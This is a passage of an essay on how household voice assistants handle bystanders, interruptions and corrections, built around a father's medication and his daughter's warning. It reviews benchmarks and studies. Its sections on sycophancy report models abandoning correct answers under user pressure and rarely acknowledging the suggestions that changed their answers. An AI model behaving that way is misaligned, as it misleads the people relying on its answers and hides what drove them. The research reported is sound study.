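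For a young child, it seems best for a parent to sit alongside, since the parent can correct the system and comfort the child without keeping a record. By the mid-teens, open conversation plus alerts for serious danger is probably the better default. Parents might have good reason to read a teenager's transcripts after a specific threat, such as contact with a predator, but they should normally tell the teenager. If they routinely read them in secret, they could lose the trust that would lead the teenager to come to them first.

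A competent adult has a much stronger claim. The father can refuse his tablets and keep his reasons to himself. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, others must assume that an adult has capacity unless they establish otherwise, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show that he lacks it. Old age, a poor memory for commands or a diagnosis of dementia doesn't automatically give his family the right to read his conversations.

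His daughter's strongest argument is that a double dose could kill him, and that he might be grateful for her help. That is a good reason for her to call out when she hears a mistake, but a much weaker one for reading what he asked about his will or his loneliness, because those conversations have nothing to do with his tablets. If she wants to help when she is away, he could let her see whether he has confirmed each dose and keep everything else private.

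He could choose in advance what she may see, and when, in case he later finds some decisions harder to make. His answer might change as his illness progresses, so the assistant should ask again from time to time, preferably when she isn't in the room. He should also be able to withdraw his permission without having to explain why to her.

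## Can a system tell who is speaking and to whom?

The father can keep his questions private from his daughter, and she can correct a wrong answer, only if the assistant can tell the two of them apart. A system that obeyed every voice wouldn't need to know who is speaking or to whom, but each of the four views requires the assistant to recognise something different, within a second or two and while people are still talking. An assistant that answers only to its user has to recognise his voice. One that treats bystanders' words as information has to notice that a second person spoke, but doesn't need to know who she is. One that ranks people by role has to identify every speaker. One that anyone can stop has to recognise the least, but it still has to work out whether somebody shouted "Stop!" at it or at the dog, and whether the person who says "carry on" may restart it.

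### Four tasks and their errors

An assistant recognises a speaker by comparing voiceprints. If u is the voiceprint that the father recorded at set-up and v comes from the words the assistant has just heard, software typically scores their similarity as

s = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

and accepts the speaker as the father if s is above a chosen threshold. A low threshold lets other people pass as him, and a high one shuts him out when he has a cold. Relatives are a particular problem because their voices are often alike. In 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons set up voice recognition on his HSBC bank account, and his non-identical twin got in by imitating him. A single shouted word also gives the software very little speech to compare.

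When two people talk at once, their voices reach the microphone as one waveform. Software can try to split it into two recordings, or keep one recording and mark who spoke when. Either way, it may lose the quieter voice, run two half-sentences together or attribute one person's words to the other.

The assistant's own speech can also get mixed up with other people's. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of feeding incoming speech to a model while it talks. The version that merged incoming speech with the model's own words answered 72% of interruptions, against 32% for the version that kept them separate. But when the merged version failed to stop for an interruption, its answer often became incoherent, apparently because the interruption had leaked into it.

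People tend to face the person they are addressing, and *BEARING* (2026) describes gaze and head position as strong cues to whom someone is talking to. The direction a voice comes from helps to identify the speaker but is much less useful for identifying the addressee. A kitchen device without a camera therefore has to rely mostly on wording, tone and what people said before. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) cites research in which considering the user's previous request cut false alarms in follow-up conversations by 20% to 40%. In another study it cites, ten seconds of context worked better than the latest remark alone, but using more than 15 seconds made the results worse because the older talk was irrelevant.

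Language models can usually tell whether a remark is meant for them when the addressee is clear. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested three models on 880 such remarks in a virtual environment. Two were correct about 99% of the time. The third, nemotron3, answered every remark addressed to it, but also 62% of those addressed to somebody else, often when the speaker had used the other person's name.

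Many remarks have more than one addressee. When the daughter calls out "He's already had them!", "he" suggests she is talking to the assistant, but she presumably wants her father to hear it too. According to *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (2026), though, most researchers have treated identifying the addressee as choosing one label, such as a particular person or the whole group.

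An assistant that knows who spoke to whom still has to decide whether the group wants to hear from it. It can answer a question that somebody else was about to answer, or stay silent while everyone waits for it. *MuVAP* (2026) points out that in a group, a system has to predict who will speak next as well as when the current speaker will finish, and argues that the system needs to see people to do this.

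### Speech that overlaps with the assistant's

The best-known test of these abilities dates from July 2025. Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *FULL-DUPLEX-BENCH V1.5*, played synthetic speech to voice assistants while the assistants were talking. They used four scenarios:

- In 200 clips, the user interrupts with a new request, and the assistant should stop and answer it.
- In 99 clips, the user murmurs something like "uh-huh", and the assistant should carry on.
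- In 100 clips, the user speaks to somebody else, for example to tell his grandmother that he is fine. The researchers made the voice 8 decibels quieter and added faint echoes, as if he had turned away. The assistant should carry on.
- In another 100 clips, a different person talks in the background about something unrelated. This voice is 15 decibels quieter, muffled and echoing. Again, the assistant should carry on.

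The researchers used a language model to classify transcripts of what the assistant said next by whether the assistant responded to the overlapping speech, resumed what it was saying, expressed uncertainty, or did something else, such as falling silent. They also timed how long the assistant took to stop talking and to start again.

OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime answered 78% of the genuine interruptions, the most of the five systems, but it also answered 91% of the remarks to other people and 93% of the background speech. In all four scenarios, it stopped an average of about 0.2 seconds after the other speech began. That is barely enough time to say a short word, so it must have been reacting to sound rather than meaning.

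Amazon's Nova Sonic, by contrast, carried on through 98% of the background speech but answered only 24% of genuine interruptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Live carried on after 99% of the remarks to other people, but it answered 70% of the background speech and just 33% of interruptions. Gemini may have relied on phrases such as "Hey Grandma", which show that the user is talking to someone else, whereas a stranger's background chatter may contain no such clue.

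### Scores from 2026

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), the Chinese retailer JD.com reports scores for its Joy-Duplex and for Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Live, which it tested through Google's commercial interface. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for a system from the company AveraLabs.

| System (scores in %) | Interruptions answered | Remarks to others answered | Remarks to others, carried on | Background speech answered | Background speech, carried on |
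|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78 | 91 | 2 | 93 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33 | 0 | 99 | 70 | 30 |
| Nova Sonic | 24 | 10 | 90 | 1 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 77 | 27 | 66 | 28 | 66 |
| Joy-Duplex | 88 | 17 | 72 | 10 | 85 |
| AveraLabs system | 42 | 8 | 25 | 6 | 23 |

Gemini 3.1 Live answers interruptions about as often as GPT-4o Realtime did, with far fewer false alarms. Joy-Duplex does better still, but its lead over Gemini on remarks addressed to other people could be partly luck. With 100 clips per scenario, a score of 27% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

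A false alarm rate of 27% is still too high for a busy kitchen, where people talk to each other much more often than they interrupt the assistant. Suppose that while the assistant is speaking one evening, the father interrupts it 5 times and makes 20 remarks to his family, and the microphone picks up 20 background remarks. At the rates in the table, Gemini 3.1 Live would answer about 4 of the interruptions and 11 of the other remarks. Joy-Duplex would answer about 4 interruptions and 5 other remarks, so more than half of its answers would still be unwanted.

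Joy-Duplex owes its balance to a filter that runs before the main model:

1. It cuts the incoming audio into slices of 160 milliseconds.
2. After each slice, a small language model transcribes any new words and judges whether the person is still speaking, has finished or has only murmured agreement.
3. When a sentence is complete, the small model accepts or rejects it. It should reject noise, background talk and speech directed at somebody else.
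4. Only an accepted sentence triggers the much larger model that composes answers. JD.com can add a voice check so that only an authorised person can trigger it.

This is efficient, but for bystander oversight it gives an important decision to the wrong model. If the small model filtered out the daughter's warning as background talk, the larger model, which is better at judging whether the warning mattered, would not respond to it.

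Every 80 milliseconds, the AveraLabs system produces part of a word, a pause, or a signal that it is starting or ending a silence. Fixed rules block invalid outputs, such as a word when the system is supposed to be listening. Chen and colleagues added this ability to an existing model with about 30 hours of computing on a single chip.

Its false alarm rates are the lowest of the 2026 systems in the table. The benchmark also requires a system to resume speaking after a remark to someone else, but this one seldom did. After about two-thirds of these remarks, it neither answered nor resumed, and instead fell silent, said something irrelevant or expressed uncertainty. The benchmark counts silence as a failure, though in the kitchen, the daughter might want the system to fall silent when an unfamiliar voice cuts in.

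Other developers' systems handle nearly all interruptions by the user in benchmark tests. *DiffuPlex* (2026) reports systems that answered 95% and 96% of them on this benchmark. *D2* (2026) reports a system that gave way to 99.5% of interruptions in the benchmark's first version, which has no scenes with other people. Lu and colleagues also left out the two scenarios about side talk and background speech when they used version 1.5. A developer can therefore report that a system handles interruptions very well without showing how it behaves when other people are in the room.

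A system can react faster if it decides before the speaker has finished. *HiThink Turn* (2026) compared a system that waited until it was ready to respond with one that could also react as soon as it detected an interruption. Reacting early raised the success rate from 89% to 98% and cut the average decision time from 3.4 to 1.3 seconds. But a system that reacts to the first few words has less evidence about who is speaking and why. For example, "He's already" could begin a warning about tablets or gossip about a neighbour.

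### No useful bystander in the test

Lin and colleagues designed their benchmark around one user, and its scoring fits the view that an assistant should answer only to that person. The user sometimes makes a relevant request and sometimes talks to somebody else. As in SH-Bench, nobody else ever says anything that matters to the user.

If a test counts every response to background speech as a false alarm, a system could get a perfect score on that speech by ignoring any voice that is quiet, muffled or unfamiliar. A daughter calling from the next room might be all three. If she noticed a double dose of medication and the assistant responded to her warning, the test would count that response as a false alarm.

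Better addressee detection wouldn't fix this, and could make it worse. If she had called out, "Dad, you've already had them!", an assistant that ignored all speech addressed to other people would have kept telling him to take his tablets. The recordings from homes showed that people often correct an assistant by talking to each other. The assistant therefore needs to determine separately whether a remark is addressed to it and whether the remark is relevant to what it is doing.

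The benchmark lets an assistant check whether a remark was meant for it, but the five systems hardly ever did. In the two scenarios with side talk and background speech, they expressed uncertainty in at most 2% of cases.

A later version, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), tests corrections, but only when users correct themselves. For example, a synthetic customer might order a cold coffee and then ask for a hot one. GPT-Realtime, the successor to GPT-4o Realtime, scored about 4 out of 5 for handling such changes, well ahead of two open systems when the conversation moved quickly. Lee and colleagues' test of third-party interruptions does include bystanders who say something useful, but they speak before the assistant begins its reply.

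### Several people in one conversation

Commercial voice assistants now manage a conversation with one person fairly well. On InteractionBench, which plays the same recorded speech to every system, GPT-Realtime passed 70% of the conversational timing items and Gemini Live passed 77%, according to results that Chen and colleagues reproduce. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the assistants in group conversations, where they did much worse.

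In one part of that test, three synthetic people and the assistant play a word game in two teams, each with a leader and a follower. When a leader says a word, the other team's follower has to reply. The assistant is one of the followers, so it should reply to the other team's leader and stay silent after its own. It should speak in exactly half the cases, so a system that always answered would score 50%.

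All 12 voice systems, including GPT-Realtime and Gemini 3.1 Live, scored between 46% and 53%. OpenAI has since released newer versions of GPT-Realtime. Telling some of the systems that several people might be talking made no real difference to their timing. GPT-Realtime got 76% right and Gemini 2.5 Live 68% when a single person explained the rules and played the game with them, so the rules weren't the main obstacle.

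The researchers then gave the text model Gemini 3.1 Pro a perfect transcript of the game. It scored 49% without speaker labels and 98% with anonymous labels such as "Speaker 1". Shih and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is working out who spoke from the sound, not reasoning about whose turn it is.

That is probably right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's results complicate it. When it listened to recordings of group discussions, without having to reply in real time, it named the right speaker in 78% of the questions that asked for a name, but it still got only 53% in the game. The deciding turn in the game can be a single word, such as "Book", which may be too short to recognise a voice from, and a shout of "Stop!" would be equally short.

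Ma and colleagues found more encouraging results in conversations where the wording showed whom people were addressing. MiniCPM-o 4.5 spoke after 95.5% of requests that named the assistant and after only 4% of remarks to other people or devices. Other models were very poor at staying silent, and PersonaPlex spoke in about 96% of the cases where it should not have.

However, people in a family often don't use names. Ma and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro transcripts that stated who said what. It responded to 95% of requests that named the assistant, but to only 30% of matching requests where it had to infer from context that the speaker was addressing it. Even if a cautious assistant transcribed speech and identified speakers perfectly, it would miss most requests that don't name it.

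Training on real conversations may help. In *Speak or Stay Silent* (2026), Bhagtani and colleagues had language models decide whether to speak at each of 120,000 moments from sources including recorded meetings and the sitcom *Friends*. They concluded, according to *When2Speak* (2026), that models need explicit training to use the context well. But the models worked from text, so their decisions don't test whether a model can also recognise the voices.

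### Using a voice as a key

Mistaking one person for another does the most harm when the assistant is guarding private information. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech models on whether they would keep one person's secrets from a later user of the same device. The test has 7,107 items in English and Chinese, with about 33 hours of mostly synthetic speech.

The test has three levels. At the easiest, a speaker tells the model something and asks it not to share this with anyone, so the model should refuse every later request for that information. At the second, the speaker says something like "Let's keep this between us", and the model should reveal the secret only if it hears the same voice again. At the third, the speaker mentions something obviously private, such as a worrying medical test, without asking for secrecy. The model has to recognise that the information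 is private and share it only with that speaker.

Most open models made the right decision about half the time when that decision depended on the speaker's voice. A model that ignored the voice and either always kept the secret or always revealed it would do about as well. The best commercial models did better but still struggled when nobody had told them that something was private. The models showed the same pattern of failures on recordings by 18 volunteers. Wang and colleagues improved one model by training it on about 4,000 hours of speech, so current methods can reduce the problem. The commercial models they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, are no longer Google's latest.

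The researchers argue that a separate voice check, like the one Apple's Siri uses, isn't enough for a shared home. It either requires everyone to register beforehand or keeps each person's history completely separate, which makes the assistant less useful to the household. That objection is fair for shopping lists and dinner plans. But the father probably wants complete separation for his medical questions, and a model that guesses who is speaking is a poor substitute for it.

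### Children, accents, impaired speech and noisy kitchens

Most of these tests use clean synthetic voices, which makes them easier than conditions in a real home. Shih and colleagues deliberately chose voices that sounded very different from each other, and nobody in their recordings talks over another speaker. About a quarter of the speech overlaps in the standard collection of real meetings they used for comparison. Ma and colleagues warn that their synthetic English scenes don't represent real populations or the acoustics of real rooms.

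Tests with synthetic speech can miss problems that appear with real speech. In the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench, when the user paused mid-sentence, GPT-Realtime wrongly started talking in 1% of the synthetic clips but 12% of the clips recorded from people. Someone with Parkinson's disease or a speech difficulty after a stroke may pause for longer than the people in those recordings, so the assistant may interrupt them more often. A strict filter might also mistake the synthetic voice of a person's speech aid for the television.

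Accents and dialects matter because an assistant can't act on a warning it has misheard. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from five large American companies. The systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but that doesn't show that the gap has closed. If an assistant often mishears a family's carer because of her accent, her corrections will fail more often than a relative's, and she may stop making them.

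Parental controls that rely on recognising a child's registered voice may stop working as the child grows and the voice changes, and visiting friends won't have registered at all. Guessing speakers' ages instead would be unreliable. JoyAI-Talker identified speakers' ages correctly in 77% of cases on a standard test, and Qwen3-Omni, an older open model, in 65%. An assistant that made this many mistakes could give a child an adult's permissions, or treat a woman with a high voice as a child and ignore her when she tried to correct it.

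Background noise can greatly worsen the answers of a system trained only on clean speech. When Chen and colleagues added faint room hiss to 13 test questions, the score for such a model's answers fell from 4.3 to 1.1 on a scale of 1 to 5. Training with similar noise, and letting the parts of the model that process sound adapt to it, prevented the drop. The test was tiny, but the drop was very large. A running tap and an extractor fan are much louder than room hiss, and the noise changes whenever somebody turns one of them off.

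Microphones can also miss speech when the speaker is far away or facing another direction. In *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026), the microphones missed people who spoke too quietly and people who turned to talk to a robot called T-AUTO. A device could similarly miss the daughter calling from another room with her back to it.

Some researchers have started to use more realistic recordings. Ma and colleagues describe WearVox, a set of 3,842 recordings made with AI glasses while bystanders were present. One of its tasks is to reject side talk, so that task does not cover useful remarks from bystanders. *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) reports that the third version of Full-Duplex-Bench uses real speech with five kinds of disfluency, which should help show how assistants treat people who hesitate.

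A better test for bystander oversight would use recordings of families in their own kitchens, including children, older people and people with impaired speech. Bystanders would sometimes give a relevant warning, sometimes give a mistaken one, and sometimes talk about something else. Researchers should report results separately for each group of speakers, because an average of 90% could hide that an assistant rarely understood older people.

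Until systems pass such a test, a household assistant shouldn't rely on voice alone to unlock a door, reveal a medical question or change a prescription reminder. It could ask the person to confirm on their own phone, but it doesn't need confirmation for a request to pause.

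## Should a system stop, adjust or carry on after an interjection?

Even if the kitchen assistant picks up the daughter's words clearly, distinguishes her from her father and recognises that she is talking about his tablets, it still has to choose a response. Letting bystanders "override" a system can mean four different things. The assistant could stop talking, so that the father hears no more of the wrong advice. It could revise its answer. It could undo an action it has started, such as unlocking a pill dispenser. Or it could store the correction, so that it doesn't tell him to take the same tablets an hour later.

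A system can stop talking, revise its answer, reverse an action or remember a correction without doing the others. An assistant that stops at every sound may repeat the same advice when it starts again. If it says "Sorry, you've already had them" while the dispenser drawer slides open, it has revised its answer but hasn't stopped the dispenser. Remembering a correction is also risky, because a false entry in a medication record could mislead the whole family for weeks.

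### What people do when somebody talks over them

People don't treat every interjection as a request to stop. *Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) studied about 20 hours of unscripted conversation between pairs of people. It identified moments when a listener spoke while the other person was mid-thought, and sorted them into three kinds. A backchannel, such as "mm-hm", signals support. A collaboration offers something useful, such as a forgotten name or a correction, without trying to take over. An interruption is an attempt to take over.

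They also classified what the speaker did next. Some speakers carried on as if nothing had happened, some yielded, and others adapted by responding to the listener while they kept talking. In one conversation, the listener supplied a name the speaker was searching for, and the speaker used it and went on.

The researchers used a test called Duplex Cue to compare these people with PersonaPlex, an open full-duplex model. They gave the model up to two minutes of a conversation, then had it take over the speaker's part just before the listener spoke. The listener's recorded voice continued while the model talked for ten seconds. Of 300 selected moments, 208 gave a usable comparison.

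| What the listener did | Who responded | Carried on (%) | Adapted (%) | Yielded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backchannel (81 pairs) | People | 71.6 | 23.5 | 4.9 |
| | PersonaPlex | 70.4 | 21.0 | 8.6 |
| Collaboration (66 pairs) | People | 22.7 | 68.2 | 9.1 |
| | PersonaPlex | 42.4 | 34.8 | 22.7 |
| Interruption (61 pairs) | People | 14.8 | 45.9 | 39.3 |
| | PersonaPlex | 16.4 | 32.8 | 50.8 |

People yielded to only 39.3% of interruptions, so a benchmark that counts only a prompt stop as correct would mark most of their responses wrong. The model differed most from people in how it responded to helpful contributions. It adapted about half as often as they did, ignored the listener more often, and stopped talking more often.

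These figures come from one model, which had one attempt at each moment, and from conversations with no bystander. The labels are also uncertain. Reviewers could see the speaker's reaction when deciding whether a remark was a collaboration, so the definition accounts for part of the 68.2%. An AI system did much of the labelling, and a human reviewer agreed with it on only 14 of 20 collaborations and 35 of 51 "adapted" responses. A plain "yeah" also counted as adapting, so the results don't show how often anyone used a correction.

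The way people handle interjections may be the wrong model for an assistant that gives medical advice. Adjusting mid-sentence works well for small corrections. If a user's daughter says that the pharmacy closes at six, not seven, the assistant can say "six, then" and continue. But if she warns that her father would be taking a double dose, the assistant should stop talking before it does anything else, because he might reach for the packet as soon as he hears "yes".

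### Robots that finish their sentence

In *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025) tried to make a robot called Luna yield only when it should, using a language model to judge why somebody had interrupted. Luna kept talking when people agreed or offered help, sometimes nodding and saying "yes". It answered requests for clarification and then returned to its point. It yielded to most attempts to take over, and it was programmed to yield immediately when it heard its name or the word "stop".

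Twenty-one young adults played a survival game and debated capital punishment with a robot called Luna, which handled 104 of their 111 interruptions successfully. The researchers estimated that the robot would have handled 27% of the same interruptions successfully if it had ignored them all, and 85% if it had always yielded.

Luna's advantage over a robot that always yielded is therefore ten interruptions, which it gained by talking through friendly remarks such as "okay". It also talked through four attempts to take over, which the simpler robot would have handled correctly. All four people succeeded on a second try. Missing some first attempts in order to avoid stopping for friendly remarks is reasonable in a game, but not when somebody is about to take medicine.

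One of Luna's rules would be dangerous in the kitchen. If someone objected within five seconds of the robot starting to speak, it said something like "Let me finish my thought" and summarised the rest before yielding. Cao and colleagues based the rule on how people defend their turn in online videos of discussions, talk shows and press briefings. The daughter would probably call out just after the assistant said "yes", and this rule would make the assistant keep talking.

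*Let Me Finish First* (Cumbal, Kantharaju and colleagues, 2024) compared three strategies for handling interruptions. Forty adults, in pairs, questioned animated aliens on a screen and tried to collect five pieces of information from each. One alien ignored interruptions. Another stopped, answered and then resumed. The third stopped to listen, but said something like "Hold on, let me finish first" and completed its point before answering. A hidden person interpreted the participants' speech, so software misunderstandings had little effect on the comparison.

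| Strategy | Information collected (out of 5) | Likability (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 4.25 | 3.83 |
| Yield and answer | 4.85 | 3.76 |
| Acknowledge, finish, then answer | 4.15 | 3.11 |

In the game Cumbal and colleagues studied, people got the most information from the alien that yielded, but they liked the one that ignored them just as much. Cumbal and colleagues suggest that participants attributed its lack of response to technical limits, whereas the alien that insisted on finishing seemed rude. Likability is therefore a poor guide to whether an interjection had any effect. The game rewarded interrupting, and both people in each pair were users, so a bystander might react differently.

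### Whether the answer changes

An assistant may stop when interrupted but still ignore what the person said. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial voice models from 2025 for this problem. A simulated user made a request, then interrupted with new information a fixed time after the assistant began to answer. Human reviewers wrote a list of requirements for each conversation, and a model passed only if it met all of them.

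Over 200 conversations, Grok Voice Agent passed 48.5%, GPT-Realtime 45%, Amazon's Nova Sonic 2 26.5% and Gemini 2.5 Live 16.5%. Modi and colleagues sorted nearly all of the failures into three types:

- In "contextual inertia", the model fails to apply the new information, even if it acknowledges it. One assistant accepted that the user was avoiding caffeine and then recommended a drink that contained it.
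- In "interruption amnesia", the model forgets something it had been doing correctly, such as giving times in two time zones.
- In "objective displacement", the model deals with the interruption and abandons the original request.

In the kitchen, contextual inertia would be the most dangerous failure. If the assistant said "Thanks, I'll bear that in mind" and then told the father to take two white tablets, both he and his daughter might think it had checked. Objective displacement would be less obvious, because the assistant might talk about the tablets he has already had and never mention the eye drops that are still due.

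These pass rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because a conversation entered the benchmark only after one of the models had seemed to fail on it. In a smaller comparison, the researchers delivered the same information after the assistant had finished speaking, and failures fell from 92 to 55. Interruptions made the task harder, although some of the drop may have come from choosing conversations that had already gone wrong once. Waiting for the assistant to finish wouldn't solve the problem, since 55 failures remained. The user was always the one interrupting, so the models didn't have to decide whether to believe somebody else.

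### Undoing what has started

If a user interjects after a system has begun to act, the system has to redo the affected steps as well as change its answer. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate websites, describes a case in which the user changed the starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map. The successful agent went back, edited the starting point and recalculated both routes before it answered. An agent that only reworded its reply would have given times for the wrong journey.

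When somebody interrupts a live model that has asked an app to do something, the app receives a notice to cancel the request, according to pub.dev's *LiveServerToolCallCancellation class*, a reference page for Google's Firebase software. If the action has already had effects, the app "may attempt to undo" them, but Google leaves it to the app's developer to work out how.

The assistant can easily restore a reminder or lock the dispenser again. It can't unsend a message to the doctor, though it can send a correction, and it can't take back a tablet that the father has swallowed. A cautious design would therefore delay the irreversible step, for example by keeping the drawer locked until the assistant has finished speaking and nobody has objected.

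The daughter's shout should be enough for the system to keep a locked drawer closed. But cancelling an order for more tablets is an instruction, like cancelling a reminder, so the system needs her father's agreement unless he has authorised her to give it.

### When the correction is wrong

If the daughter is thinking of the morning's tablets, an assistant that simply agrees with her could make her father miss a dose, so it matters how easily models abandon a correct answer.

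In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on multiple-choice questions. They added a claim supporting a different answer from the model's own and varied who made it. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and followed apparently credible sources most often.

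This gives developers another reason to label speakers. If the daughter's words reach the model under the "user" label, it may give them more weight than the same words from a third party. The model still can't tell from the label whether she is right.

The same study found that models that rarely change their answers resist good corrections as well as bad ones. On a mix of questions the models had first answered correctly and questions they had got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures rose to 27% and 98%. Instructions to resist the user's opinions also made models less likely to accept reliable sources. A developer who tells an assistant not to give in to pressure may therefore also make it ignore corrections from the pharmacist.

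The timing of an interjection also matters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models. When the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question, models trained as assistants switched to it on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the user suggested it after the model had answered, they switched on 61% to 100%. Several gave up answers they had been confident in almost as readily as ones they had been unsure about. The daughter speaks after the assistant has begun to answer, which is closer to the second case, where the models did worse.

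### Checking instead of agreeing

A challenge can also lead a model to recheck its work and correct a mistake. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, put eleven commercial models under pressure and gave six of them arithmetic problems with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 visibly redid the calculation in 15% of its replies when the user didn't object, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six politely worded objections. Most of those recalculations reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often just agreed. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently and Haiku replied without showing any work, it switched 98% of the time, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

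A system needs enough room in its reply to check its answer after an interjection. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could reply briefly or at length before they gave a final answer.

Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrected after the challenge, and k the share of right answers that it abandoned. The change in accuracy is

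(1 − a) × c − a × k

The challenge therefore helps when a < c / (c + k). Lee challenged every answer, but people in a kitchen mostly speak up when something sounds wrong, so the useful number is how often their challenges are justified. If w is the share of challenged answers that were wrong, then a = 1 − w, and challenges help when

w > k / (c + k)

The last column of the table applies this formula to Lee's results.

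| Model and maximum reply | Right answers abandoned, k (%) | Wrong answers corrected, c (%) | Challenges that must be justified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4 | 12.3 | 41 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6 | 43.2 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0 | 21.8 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6 | 43.1 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-7B, 256 tokens | 16.9 | 27.3 | 38 |
| OLMo-2-7B, 1,024 tokens | 19.7 | 33.7 | 37 |

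With room to reason, the two Qwen models benefit from challenges if at least about a quarter of them are justified. With short replies, that threshold rises to roughly two-fifths. By the same formula, about three-quarters of challenges would have to be justified for the two other small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), which abandoned about 42% and 43% of their correct answers under pressure but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

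This is a problem for voice assistants, because 96 tokens is about 70 words and people don't want to listen to much more than that. A model that reasons only in the words it speaks may agree or refuse before it can check. The assistant could instead say "One moment" and reason silently before it answers.

The daughter's correction also differs from the challenges in these tests because she supplies a fact, while "Are you sure?" adds no information. The assistant can't verify that fact through further reasoning, because it isn't in the medication schedule. Her correction should therefore prompt the assistant to check wherever the evidence is, whether by asking him, suggesting that he look in the pill box, or reading a sensor on the dispenser.

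### What to remember

By default, a correction may last only as long as the session. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference* says that the model retains everything within a single session. If the session ends and the father asks again an hour later, the schedule may still show that his tablets are due, unless the product has saved the correction outside the session.

The assistant should record a correction as fact only if somebody has confirmed it, and mark the rest as uncertain. If a daughter wrongly says a dose was taken and the assistant records it as taken, the next carer to read the record would see her mistake as fact.

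Ordinary software should record the change in the model's answer, and what the father confirmed, when it happens, so that the record doesn't depend on the model's own account of why it changed its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that nine of eleven leading models acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer.

The assistant also has to track how much of its answer the listener heard. Luna estimated this from its average speaking speed and was sometimes wrong. In one case, a participant said "okay" as Luna was about to suggest a parachute. Luna resumed by explaining that "it" could serve as a shelter, although it had never said "parachute". In the same way, an assistant interrupted during a medical answer could leave out "but not with alcohol" because it had wrongly counted those words as spoken.

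### A reply for the kitchen

When the daughter calls out "He's already had them!", the assistant should stop talking at once and keep the dispenser locked. It needs little evidence to justify pausing, for the reasons given earlier. It shouldn't then repeat its advice as though nobody had spoken, or say "You're right", because it doesn't know whether she is.

It could say, "I heard someone say you've already had them. Please don't take any yet. Is this evening's compartment empty?" The father then knows why the answer stopped and can correct the assistant if it misheard. The question is about the evening because that is where his daughter is most likely to have made a mistake. She can hear it too, and may realise she was thinking of breakfast.

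If he finds the compartment empty and remembers taking the tablets, the assistant should record the dose as taken at the time he confirms, silence tonight's reminder and leave tomorrow's unchanged. If the tablets are still there and his daughter agrees she meant the morning, the assistant can tell him the evening dose is due and finish its original answer, including any eye drops.

Sometimes neither of them will be sure. The compartment may be empty because somebody forgot to fill it. The assistant should then leave the dose marked "unconfirmed" and suggest he call his pharmacist before taking any more, because the safest choice depends on the medicine.
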